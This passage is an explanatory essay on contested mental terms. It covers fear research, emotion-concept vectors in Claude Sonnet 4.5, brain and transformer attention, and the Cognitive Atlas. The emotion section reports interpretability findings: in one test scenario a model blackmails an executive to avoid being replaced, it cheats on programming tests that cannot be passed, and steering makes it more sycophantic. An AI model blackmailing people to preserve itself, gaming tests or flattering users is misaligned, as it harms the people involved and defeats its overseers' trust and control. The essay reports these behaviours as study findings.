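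The other reason was evidence that the amygdala's response and the feeling of fear can each occur without the other. When researchers show people a threatening picture too briefly for them to see it consciously, the amygdala and the sweat glands can respond even though the people report no fear. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three people with damage to both amygdalae inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which causes a sensation of suffocation. All three panicked, including the woman who had not feared the snakes. In LeDoux's account, the defensive circuit still contributes to fear indirectly, by changing the body and directing attention, and the feeling arises when the person becomes aware of being in danger.

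LeDoux thought that distinguishing defensive behaviour from felt fear would help patients. Laboratories often test anxiety drugs by checking whether they make rodents freeze less or explore more. If the behaviour and the feeling depend on partly different processes, a drug could make someone less avoidant without making them feel less afraid. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine developed this argument in 2016 as a *two-system framework*, with one system for defensive responses and another for feelings.

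### The dispute among fear researchers

Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington rejected the framework in their 2018 paper *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear*. They hold that fear is a single state, produced by a central generator that evolved for defence, and that freezing, a racing heart and the feeling of fear are all outputs of it. Researchers can alter each output separately, but the same upstream brain regions trigger them all, so measuring any one output gives evidence about the whole state. Fanselow and Pennington objected that LeDoux's definition would reduce the study of fear to the study of what people say about their feelings, and that decades of animal research would no longer count as research on fear.

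The dissociations that LeDoux relies on do not settle this, because one measure of fear may be more sensitive than another. A person who sweats at an unseen picture but reports no fear may be in a fear state strong enough to affect the skin but too weak to report. The carbon dioxide experiment is harder for Fanselow and Pennington to explain, since people still felt fear after losing the structure usually considered central to the generator. But they could argue that a threat from inside the body reaches the generator by a different route.

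In 2019, Dean Mobbs brought together several of the main participants in an exchange entitled *Viewpoints: Approaches to defining and investigating fear*. LeDoux again identified fear with the awareness of being in danger. Fanselow defined it as a system of brain and behaviour that protects animals from predators and other dangers. Ralph Adolphs preferred to define it by its function of connecting kinds of threat to kinds of behaviour, and Barrett described instances of fear as a varied population with no common essence. They agreed on most of the experimental findings but disagreed about which of them should determine the meaning of the word.

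Many laboratories now write "threat conditioning", but "fear conditioning" remains common. The US National Institute of Mental Health's research framework lists the construct as "acute threat", with "fear" beside it in quotation marks. The two meta-analyses also mix old and new terms. Lindquist and colleagues put "fear learning" in quotation marks when they discussed rats, and three years later Wager and colleagues wrote of learned associations between cues and threats. Both teams kept "fear" for the human category, which included studies where people only looked at frightened faces, so neither followed LeDoux's rule strictly.

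### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Chatbots often write as though they were pleased, worried or sorry. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal causes of this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate", "sleepy" and "stubborn". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion, without using the word or a close synonym.

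The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. Let $\bar h_e$ be the average for emotion $e$. The first version of the emotion's vector is

$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common. To remove other irrelevant variation, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions in which they varied, and removed those directions from $v_e$, much as ablation removes a direction from a model's activations. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

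This procedure yields a vector for any word on the list, so it cannot show that there are 171 emotions or that the English words divide them correctly. Sofroniew and colleagues say it would work equally well for concepts unrelated to emotion. The relevant evidence is how the vectors are arranged and what they do.

Emotion vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the cheerful wording was otherwise identical.

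The arrangement resembles the one psychologists find in people's descriptions of emotion. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at $r = 0.81$ and the second with arousal at $r = 0.66$.

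In the pooled brain studies, by contrast, valence predicted brain activity poorly. The difference is less surprising given that the human ratings are of emotion words and the model learned from text that people wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues expected the model to match the ratings, and suspect that a much simpler program applied to the same words might find a similar structure. The match shows that the model has learned how people talk about emotions, but it is little evidence that the model and the brain produce emotional behaviour in similar ways.

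### Effects on preferences and behaviour

Steering provides better evidence that the vectors matter. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher ($r = 0.71$), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower ($r = -0.74$).

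The researchers then added one vector at a time to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over some alternative half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's original correlation with preference predicted the effect of adding it well ($r = 0.85$).

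Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible for replacing it is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Slight steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while equally strong steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time under strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% of the time under strong steering towards it.

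The effects of steering depend on more than whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while steering towards "desperate", which is as unpleasant as "sad", increased it. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with stronger anger the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. These differences are a reason not to merge the vectors into a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant.

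Steering the model's activations towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, in that it was more likely to give in to users or endorse their delusions. Steering away from these emotions made it harsher. Some sycophantic behaviour may therefore share a cause with ordinary warmth, so suppressing one could weaken the other. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for honest disagreement, expressed warmly.

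The team calls this *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional humans and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The term does not imply that the model feels anything, and the paper lists several differences from human emotion.

- The model has no body, and so no racing heart, hormones or facial muscles. It also lacks the circuits that evolution gave animals.
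- Human emotions usually belong to one first-person point of view. The same vectors serve for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. The model does distinguish the current speaker from the other one, but it has no set of vectors that the team could identify as the assistant's own.
- Human emotions tend to last. The vectors follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, so a model that seems sad throughout a conversation may be retrieving the concept afresh at each step.

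The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else, and it identified the hidden emotion from 15 options 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most contained little emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that such probes miss.

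### Replications in open models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis of valence in two much smaller open models. They used the same 171 words with nine stories for each. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence at up to 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B, close to the 0.81 in Claude.

These are the best values over all layers, so they somewhat overstate the agreement. The correlation varied widely between layers. In Gemma it peaked early and then collapsed, while in Apertus it was near zero for the first half of the network and rose sharply afterwards. The result for arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. With stories by Apertus, neither model's correlation exceeded 0.21, and with stories by Gemma the highest was 0.45. Van der Ben and colleagues replicated the arrangement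 of the vectors but did not test their effects, because they did not steer the models.

Vectors made from a model's own stories might reflect how models write about emotion. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, instead used Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. They measured how easily a classifier could separate each pair of emotions in a model's activations, then used these measurements as distances to map the emotions. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. They used only comments that the model itself had labelled correctly, fewer than a fifth of the total, which probably made the emotions look more distinct. Even so, the results show that the valence structure is not limited to Claude or to invented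 stories.

### Williams's objection

A direction can correlate with valence without working like valence. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) sets aside the question of consciousness and asks whether any state in a language model has the causal role of feeling good or bad. He accepts that Sofroniew and colleagues, and two other teams with similar aims, have found internal states that are positive or negative, vary in strength and respond sensibly to events. But he argues that several states other than pleasure and displeasure would pass the same tests.

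A system can have a *preference* for one thing over another without enjoying what it chooses, as a person with an addiction may pursue a drug that no longer gives pleasure. A *value judgement* can also come with little feeling, as when a calm chess player recognises that the game is going badly. *Attributing a feeling to others* is different from having it, so a person can know that a friend is sad without being sad. *Role-play* can involve keeping track of a feeling in order to portray it, as an actor does with a character's pain.

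The last two are especially strong given the evidence from Claude. If the same vector is active when the model reads about a frightened character, predicts that a user is frightened, and writes a worried reply, it is most naturally described as representing the concept of fear, no matter who is afraid. This doesn't show that the fear is the model's own, a property Williams calls "mineness". He grants that humans probably also use some of the same brain machinery for their own and other people's emotions, so the overlap doesn't rule out genuine functional emotions in the model. Something else in the model might mark certain emotions as its own, but nobody has found it.

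Williams also asks for evidence of the right kind of motivation. Pleasant states make an animal seek more of whatever caused them, and unpleasant ones make it stop or withdraw. People also act on the feeling itself, for instance by taking a painkiller for a headache. Williams finds little evidence of this in the work on Claude and notes that the researchers never steered along the valence component directly. The preference experiment comes closer to showing such motivation than he allows, because adding pleasant vectors made the model choose an activity more often. But the researchers added those vectors at the words describing the activity, so the model may have represented the activity as more blissful. That would change its judgement of the activity but would not require any change in how the model itself is faring.

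Another study gave models a button that ended the conversation. Models tended to press it more in conversations they later rated as less happy, though the relation was much stronger in some models than others. Williams points out that a model trained to treat certain topics as inappropriate might both end such conversations and say that they made it sad. To test this explanation, he suggests keeping the conversation the same and steering the model along the internal direction that predicts its ratings.

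Animal research offers another test. Experimenters train an animal to approach one cue for a reward and avoid another that brings punishment, then present a cue in between. Animals in a bad state more often treat the ambiguous cue as a warning. None of the three teams has looked for this effect in a language model. Finding it would be more persuasive than another correlation with emotion words, provided the task contained no emotional language for the model to imitate.

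Williams concludes that the evidence does not establish functional valence, and he leaves open whether models have it. His requirements are demanding, and philosophers dispute some of them even for humans. Still, the correlation of 0.81 does not show that a model feels good or bad, because all four of his alternatives predict a similar correlation.

### "Functional emotions" and "defensive circuits"

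LeDoux and Anthropic's researchers both had to name a mechanism that influences emotional behaviour and may or may not involve feeling. LeDoux kept the everyday word for the feeling and gave the mechanism a new name. The Anthropic researchers, Sofroniew and colleagues, instead used the everyday word for the mechanism, adding "functional", and left the feeling unnamed.

The history of "fear" suggests that readers may forget a qualifier such as "functionally", as they forgot that neuroscientists were using "fear" in a technical sense. As Williams reports, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, said publicly in 2026 that his team finds states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added that he did not know what this meant, but listeners are likely to remember "joy" and "grief" better than "functionally".

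LeDoux's solution would be hard to apply to model activations. He could call a circuit "defensive" because researchers had established what it does for a rat, but no comparable description exists for the "desperate" vector. That vector increases blackmail and cheating, and it becomes active when a programming test fails, when a deadline approaches, and when a story includes desperate people. The name "goal-pressure vector" would fit all of these except the response to stories. The paper's own more cautious terms, "emotion vector" and "emotion concept", fit the present evidence best, since they describe what the vector represents without implying that the model is in that state.

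Whether the term "functional emotion" is a mistake depends partly on which side of the fear dispute one takes. LeDoux's definition would rule it out, because it requires an emotion to be felt. Adolphs and Fanselow would call a state "fear" if it coordinates an animal's responses to danger, whether or not anyone can establish what it feels like. By their standard, the label would be acceptable if the vectors coordinated the model's own responses in that way, and Williams's tests are a reasonable way to find out. The case is mixed under Barrett's theory, because language models have learned the words and concepts that, in her view, hold emotion categories together, but they have no bodily sensations for those concepts to interpret.

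## Attention in neuroscience and in transformers

Researchers still argue over which of two things should be called "fear". Most accept evidence that "attention" covers more than one kind of thing, but they still use the word for all of them, including following one voice in a noisy room, staying alert on a night shift and ignoring a distraction. Machine-learning researchers then borrowed the word for the central operation of the *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, and defined that operation with an exact formula.

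### Alerting, orienting and executive control

Posner and Petersen (1990), in *The Attention System of the Human Brain*, wrote that a few years earlier nobody could have outlined the anatomy of human attention even roughly. They divided attention into separate functions carried out by different brain areas. Researchers now call these the alerting, orienting and executive networks. *Disentangling the attention network test* lists the brain areas and chemical signals associated with each network.

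| Network | Function | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting | Staying ready to respond | Right frontal and parietal lobes, with noradrenaline from the brainstem |
| Orienting | Moving the focus to a place or object | Posterior parietal cortex, frontal eye fields, pulvinar and superior colliculus, with acetylcholine |
| Executive | Resolving conflicts and catching errors | Anterior cingulate and lateral prefrontal cortex |

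In *Testing the Efficiency and Independence of Attentional Networks*, Fan, McCandliss and colleagues (2002) turned this division into a half-hour test. On each trial, a person presses a key to report which way an arrow points. The arrows on either side of it may point the same way or the opposite way, and a cue may appear before the arrows. Each network's score is a difference between average reaction times.

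- Alerting is the time with no cue minus the time with a cue at both possible locations, which reveals when the arrow will appear but not where.
- Orienting is the time with a cue in the centre minus the time with a cue at the arrow's actual location.
- Executive control is the time with conflicting arrows minus the time with matching ones.

In 40 healthy adults the three scores did not correlate, which suggests that they measure separate abilities. The networks also affect each other, as separate systems can. *Testing the behavioral interaction and integration of attentional networks* (2009) reports that a correct location cue helped people overcome conflict and a misleading one made this harder.

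Unreliable scores are a bigger problem. *The interplay between cognitive biases, attention control, and social anxiety symptoms* compared 147 people's scores on odd-numbered trials with their scores on even-numbered ones. The correlations were 0.32 for alerting, 0.05 for orienting and 0.46 for executive control. Low reliability limits how strongly scores can correlate with each other. At face value, these figures imply that alerting and executive scores would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.46} = 0.38$ even if the underlying abilities were identical. Fan and colleagues found their scores reliable, but Wang, Jing and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable Attention Network Scores and Mutually Inhibited Inter-network Relationships*, also complain of low reliability. The anatomy is therefore better evidence for the division than the lack of correlation between the scores.

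Petersen and Posner (2012) divided the concept further by adding networks to their framework, but few people concluded that the word "attention" should be dropped. *Integrating brain function and structure*, which uses the three networks, describes attention as an umbrella term for diverse mechanisms. Such a term is useful for finding papers, but it doesn't name a single kind of mechanism, so learning how people stay alert gives little reason to expect that they resolve conflicts in the same way.

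### Silencing the superior colliculus

Even selective attention, the kind of attention closest to the word's everyday meaning, has turned out to involve more than one mechanism. When a monkey attends to an object, neurons in its visual cortex respond to that object more strongly or more selectively, although the image has not changed. Neuroscientists generally thought that selective attention worked through this enhancement, which frontal and parietal areas directed.

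In 2012 Alexandre Zénon and Richard Krauzlis tested this view using the superior colliculus, a structure on the roof of the midbrain that contains a map of visual space. Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon (2013) describe the experiment in *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention*. A monkey saw two patches of moving dots, and a coloured cue showed which one mattered. Later, the dots in one patch changed direction. The monkey had to press a button if the change was in the cued patch and ignore a change in the other.

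The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the colliculus. The monkeys became much worse at detecting changes in the cued patch, but only when it was in the affected part of the visual field. They could still press the button normally for a patch elsewhere, so the drug had not impaired the movement. Blindness was also an unlikely explanation, because monkeys in an earlier experiment could judge a single patch in the affected area almost as well as usual. When a second patch competed with it, they tended to report the direction of the wrong one.

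Throughout, Zénon and Krauzlis recorded neurons in two motion-processing areas of visual cortex, MT and MST. All the usual effects of attention remained. Neurons responded more when the cue pointed to their patch, and they registered the change in direction as well as before, even though the monkey often failed to report it.

The cortical enhancement is therefore not enough for normal selective attention, though it may still be necessary. A monkey might need both a clear signal from visual cortex and a second process that selects which signals guide its response. Losing either would impair the monkey, and this experiment removed only the second. Krauzlis favours a similar view in Cashin-Garbutt's interview *Selective attention* (2018), suggesting that the colliculus affects which information the animal uses, not how visual cortex represents it. Similarly, a language model may not use the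 information that a probe can decode from it.

As with the zebra finches, suddenly silencing the colliculus might also have disturbed other regions, and later work found that it does. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* reports changes in the basal ganglia. Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, found that silencing the colliculus weakened attention effects in the frontal eye fields, a part of the frontal cortex that helps control gaze. The 2013 review had argued against a route through this area because it feeds back to visual cortex, where any disturbance should have appeared. That argument now looks weaker. The 2012 result holds for the areas recorded in that study, but not for the cortex in general.

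Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, found that silencing either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus could impair performance on an attention task, so the colliculus is not "the attention centre". To compare the two structures, they measured how much each silencing injection also altered eye movements. An injection in the frontal eye fields had to alter eye movements twice as much as one in the colliculus before it impaired attention.

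### The case against the word

Anderson (2011), in *There is no such thing as attention*, argues that psychologists treat attention as a cause when it is only a label for certain results. One of his examples is his own finding that neurons in the temporal lobe fired more when a target appeared at a likely moment, which he had called an effect of "temporal attention". He had varied the timing of the target and how well a cue predicted it, so he could have said that probability affects firing. That explanation would also have predicted a larger effect from a more informative cue, while "attention" gave no prediction that definite. He recommends deleting the word from an explanation to see whether anything is lost.

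Anderson would replace the term "attention" with the vocabulary of Bayesian decisions, which describes how probable each possibility is, how good the evidence is and what is at stake. In one experiment he cites, people looked sooner at targets that were both more probable and better rewarded, and a distractor near such a target was more likely to draw their gaze by mistake. Probability and reward together explained the results better than either alone. Anderson warns that this approach can also become circular, because a researcher who infers from a fast response that a target was valuable can't then use its value to explain the speed.

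In 2014 Krauzlis and three colleagues likewise argued that attention is an effect. They proposed that circuits in the basal ganglia compete over how to interpret the current situation, and that this competition produces the selectivity we call attention. *Attention is complex* points out that their proposal still needs some form of control, which they partly assign to signals from the prefrontal cortex, so some of the control remains to be explained. Krauzlis, too, kept using the word. *What is attention?* (Yu, Krauzlis and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the set of evolved brain processes that lead to effective selection of behaviour, which is broad enough to include much ordinary decision-making.

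In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue that the word "attention" covers too many abilities, from searching a scene to doing two tasks at once, for one mechanism to explain. They also object that some theorists use the word for a bottleneck in mental processing, while others use it for the means of coping with that bottleneck.

Hommel and colleagues object to the distinction between attention and intention because what people select depends on what they plan to do. People see more accurately at a place they are about to reach for, even if their eyes stay still. Preparing to grasp makes it easier to spot an object of an unusual size, while preparing to point makes it easier to spot one in an unusual position. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the posterior parietal cortex serves attention or intention. Hommel and colleagues think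 the distinction itself is at fault, and would stop using "attention" as the name of a particular system.

### The case for keeping it

In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025), the philosopher Wayne Wu accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that scientists should often avoid treating attention as a mechanism, because attention is what they are trying to explain. But he thinks attention is still one thing to explain. In a talk in the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Attention* (2024), he compares a cue showing where something will appear with a cue showing which remembered item will matter. He counts both cases as the same kind of attention, because in each a person selects a target to do a task.

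This answers the charge of circularity. It gives less support to the claim that attention is unified, because tasks with the same description may depend on different mechanisms. It also fits orienting better than alerting, since a person can be alert before there is a target to select.

Wu was replying to the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz, who had banned the word *attention* in her laboratory for a year to see what she could explain without it. Another reply, *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025), says that the loose concept has worked well and that insisting on one definition can mislead researchers. The philosopher Henry Taylor defends a more structured version of this idea, in which attention is a *patchwork concept* whose meaning varies systematically with the aims and methods of each research programme.

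Anderson and Wu disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both deny that attention explains the effects named after it. The word does little harm as a heading for a group of phenomena, but it becomes a problem when someone observes a faster response, calls it attention and stops looking for the cause.

### The transformer operation

In a transformer, by contrast, "attention" names one mechanism. The word acquired that meaning gradually. According to *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?*, earlier attention programs were mostly designed to imitate what people look at or listen to. From about 2014, researchers added attention to networks for practical tasks such as translation. Translation networks had previously compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. With attention, a network could go back to the individual words and give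 most weight to "Deutschland" when producing "Germany". In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and made this operation the main way information moves between tokens.

An attention head multiplies each token's activations by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain these vectors for all the tokens, then

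$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\dfrac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$

Here $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps these scores from growing too large when the vectors are long. Softmax turns one token's scores $s_j$ into positive weights that sum to 1, $w_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$. The token's output is the average of the values under these weights. In a chatbot, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens.

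In a hypothetical example, an attention head helps a model choose between "are" and "is" after the words "keys on cabinet". The query at "cabinet" is $(2, 0, 0, 2)$, so $d_k = 4$ and the head divides each query-key dot product by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. Each value is simplified to a single number, positive for plural and negative for singular.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
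|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| on | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| cabinet | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | −1 |

The output is $0.665 \times 1 + 0.090 \times 0 + 0.245 \times (-1) = 0.42$, which favours "are". A fourth learned matrix converts the output back to the size of the model's activations, and the layer adds the result to them. Real heads use much longer vectors, and each layer has many heads.

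### How it compares with biological attention

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention as the ability to flexibly control limited computational resources, and says that its relation to the tool called attention in machine learning is not always clear.

| | People and other animals | A standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Too limited to process everything fully | Every head scores every available token |
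| Competition | Attending to one thing often costs another | Raising one weight lowers the others in that head only |
| What loses out | May go unnoticed | Keeps some weight and remains available to other heads |
| Guidance | Cues, goals, rewards and planned movements | Learned matrices applied to the current activations |
| Alertness | Varies with time and warning signals | No counterpart in the formula |

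The biggest difference is in capacity. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one head computes $1{,}000 \times 1{,}001 / 2 = 500{,}500$ scores, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. Attention as Lindsay defines it rations computation, but this operation adds to it. Variants that skip most pairs of tokens to reduce computation fit the definition better, as does *hard attention*, which picks out part of the input instead of averaging over all of it.

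The closest match between the two kinds of attention is competition. Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it, much as objects compete for control of an animal's behaviour. But a head has to distribute the full weight even when no token is useful. Many trained heads then put most of it on the first token of the text, almost regardless of what that token is, so a large weight does not always mean that a token is useful.

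Goals have an indirect counterpart in transformer attention, since an instruction in the prompt can change later activations and therefore the queries. A single attention head has no counterpart to executive control. If a model resolves a conflict between two instructions, many components contribute, including some outside the attention layers.

### What the formula leaves open

McDermott could complain that a program loop was called "UNDERSTAND" without evidence that it understood anything. The term "attention" in transformers is less open to this complaint, since anyone can look up exactly what the mechanism computes. The term can still mislead people into drawing conclusions that depend on its everyday meaning and don't follow from the formula.

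The token with the largest attention weight does not always influence the result most. In the example above, suppose the value for "keys" were 0.1 instead of 1. The weights would be the same, with two thirds on "keys", but the output would be $0.067 - 0.245 = -0.18$, which favours "is" because of "cabinet", a token with only a quarter of the weight. Later layers could then strengthen the output, cancel it or leave it unused.

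Anderson's deletion test works here too. Suppose a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects, and a researcher finds that several heads attended strongly to the objection. In terms of the formula, these heads gave the objection's tokens large weights in an average. This does not establish that the model gave in because it was focused on the objection. To find the cause, the researcher would have to intervene, for example by replacing the values at those tokens with values from a conversation where the user did not object, and then check whether the model keeps its answer.

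## Expert catalogues of mental terms and newly coined words

Researchers will struggle to agree on whether "attention" names one thing if each of them defines it differently. Some neuroscientists have therefore compiled shared catalogues of definitions, which also record claims about how mental capacities are related and which tasks measure them. Some machine-learning researchers have begun to compile similar lists for AI systems. Others expect everyday words to mislead however carefully they are defined, and have trained models to understand newly coined words instead.

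### The Cognitive Atlas

The Cognitive Atlas is a public website that Russell Poldrack and his colleagues began building in 2008, two years after he concluded that strong reverse inferences would require a detailed cognitive ontology. *The cognitive atlas* (2011), which introduced the site, argues that neuroscientists need a more systematic way to represent mental processes and the tasks they use to measure them.

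The Atlas distinguishes a *concept*, which is a construct such as memory consolidation, from a *task*, which is something a participant does. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. People disagree about what the Stroop task measures, even though nearly everyone agrees on what it is.

Researchers often blur the distinction between a task and the mental process it is meant to measure. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Describing a procedure this way makes the theoretical claim that it isolates a process called working memory.

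The Atlas turns such claims into explicit *assertions*. Its designers planned several types, including these.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Is a kind of | Declarative memory is a kind of memory |
| Is a part of | Memory retrieval is a part of declarative memory |
| Is preceded by | Memory consolidation is preceded by memory encoding |
| Is measured by | Conflict processing is measured by the difference between mismatched and matched words in the Stroop task |

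The last relation follows the logic of subtraction, since it links a concept to a comparison between two conditions, not to a whole task.

Anyone can browse the Cognitive Atlas, but editing requires an approved account. Its *Contributor Guide* (2009) tells users that they may make any assertion, even if it conflicts with someone else's, and that they can record their disagreement with existing ones. One of its sample assertions is that declarative memory is the same as explicit memory. Katharina Henke's evidence that people form new associations through the hippocampus without awareness counts against this. A user who finds her evidence convincing could object to the assertion without proposing a new theory of memory. When people use a word to mean different things, the curators can split its entry. For example, "behavioral inhibition" now has separate entries for a cognitive process and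 a temperament.

### The entry for working memory

Poldrack's team used working memory as an example of a term that needs splitting. In research on monkeys, the term often means holding information in mind. In research on people, it often includes manipulating that information, for instance by putting a jumbled list of letters and numbers in order. In some research on rats, it means remembering features of a task that change over time, such as where the food is in a maze. The team suggested giving each sense its own entry.

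The site's current list of concepts does not contain those three entries. The main entry in the Cognitive Atlas defines working memory as "active maintenance and flexible updating" of information relevant to a goal, in a form that has limited capacity and resists interference. This definition combines the first two senses and leaves out the third.

The entry lists 24 tasks that contributors say measure working memory. One is digit span, in which people repeat lists of digits. Another is the n-back task, in which they watch a series of items and respond when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. One comparison listed for it is "3-back minus 1-back", which should isolate the extra load on memory. But Poldrack and Yarkoni warn that a heavier load also affects motivation and attention, and that some people may become upset when they can't keep up. They add that other researchers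 have seriously questioned whether the n-back task measures working memory.

Some of the other assertions look like mistakes. One links working memory to the "Inconsistency Scale" of a questionnaire about everyday behaviour, but that scale checks whether the person filling it in has answered similar questions consistently. The list doesn't show which assertions have the best support, and the entry cites only one paper, a 1992 article by the psychologist Alan Baddeley.

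The Cognitive Atlas' *Browse Concepts* page has 11 entries with "working memory" in their names, including visual, tactile and semantic working memory. It also lists "short-term memory" and "primary memory". Some of these terms may refer to different capacities, and others may be different names for the same one. The entry for primary memory classifies it as a kind of memory but lists no task that measures it, so a researcher could not use the entry to tell whether primary memory is distinct from the others.

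### Growth and use

In late 2009, the Atlas had nearly 800 terms, of which just over a hundred had definitions. By 2011 it had 708 concepts and 196 tasks, but fewer than 900 relations, less than one per term. In 2022, Menuet and colleagues counted more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks. The number of tasks had more than tripled since 2011, growing much faster than the number of concepts. The site now lists about 900 concepts.

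The list is unevenly maintained. "Implicit learning" appears twice, and an entry called "test term" is evidently left over from building the site.

The ten broad groups on the Cognitive Atlas's *Concept Categories* page, such as perception and language, contain 524 concepts in total, so hundreds of the concepts listed in the Atlas seem to belong to no group. BioPortal, a library of research vocabularies, last received a machine-readable copy of the Atlas in February 2021.

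Researchers nevertheless use the Atlas. *The Experiment Factory*, a collection of ready-made behavioural experiments, lets them choose tasks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Menuet and colleagues used its terms to label the brain maps that trained their decoder. The text-mining program in *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature* relies on the "is a kind of" relation to count a paper that mentions a narrow concept towards the broader one too.

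The Atlas has also become a default vocabulary for brain studies. Neurosynth, the program that links words in imaging papers to brain locations, covers more than a thousand terms, many of them not about the mind. *Transitions between cognitive topographies* kept 123 that also appear in the Atlas, and *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* kept 124. Both sets range from broad terms such as "attention" and "emotion" to much narrower ones.

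### Does a catalogue entrench its terms?

The blood-flow study took its terms from the Atlas to avoid selection bias. A fixed list does stop researchers from picking terms that suit their results, but the Atlas's contributors had already made a selection, mostly from words psychologists were using anyway. A catalogue can be excellent even if its categories are wrong, as an atlas compiled by Poldrack's imaginary phrenologists could have been. Every study that adopts the Atlas's list produces a brain map for "attention", whether or not attention is a real category, and after enough such maps the category may look better established than it is.

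*Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* makes the related complaint that most relations in existing catalogues rest on psychologists' common sense rather than data. The usual reply is that writing a claim down makes it easier to test. If two concepts are supposed to be distinct and the catalogue lists the comparisons that measure each, anyone can check whether the results differ, and statisticians have begun to do so.

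This reply is good only if the tests can change the catalogue. Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and their colleagues published their doubts about task switching in 2010, and the Atlas still lists it. One study is hardly enough to delete a concept, and the Atlas is meant to record what researchers currently think, including their disagreements. But a list of 123 terms borrowed for a brain study leaves those disagreements out.

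Poldrack and Yarkoni compare the Atlas to protein databases, which let biologists confirm that "DARPP-32" and "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B" are the same molecule. Biologists can check this by comparing sequences, but psychologists have no similarly independent way to tell whether "short-term memory" and "primary memory" are the same capacity. The Atlas is therefore more useful for agreeing on terms than for discovering which capacities exist.

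### The Research Domain Criteria

The US National Institute of Mental Health had more influence over researchers' vocabulary because it also funded their work. Around 2009 it began the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, to free research on mental illness from diagnoses based on symptoms. The DSM, the standard American diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms for a diagnosis of major depression, so two patients with that diagnosis may share only one symptom ($5 + 5 - 9 = 1$), and a discovery about one may not apply to the other.

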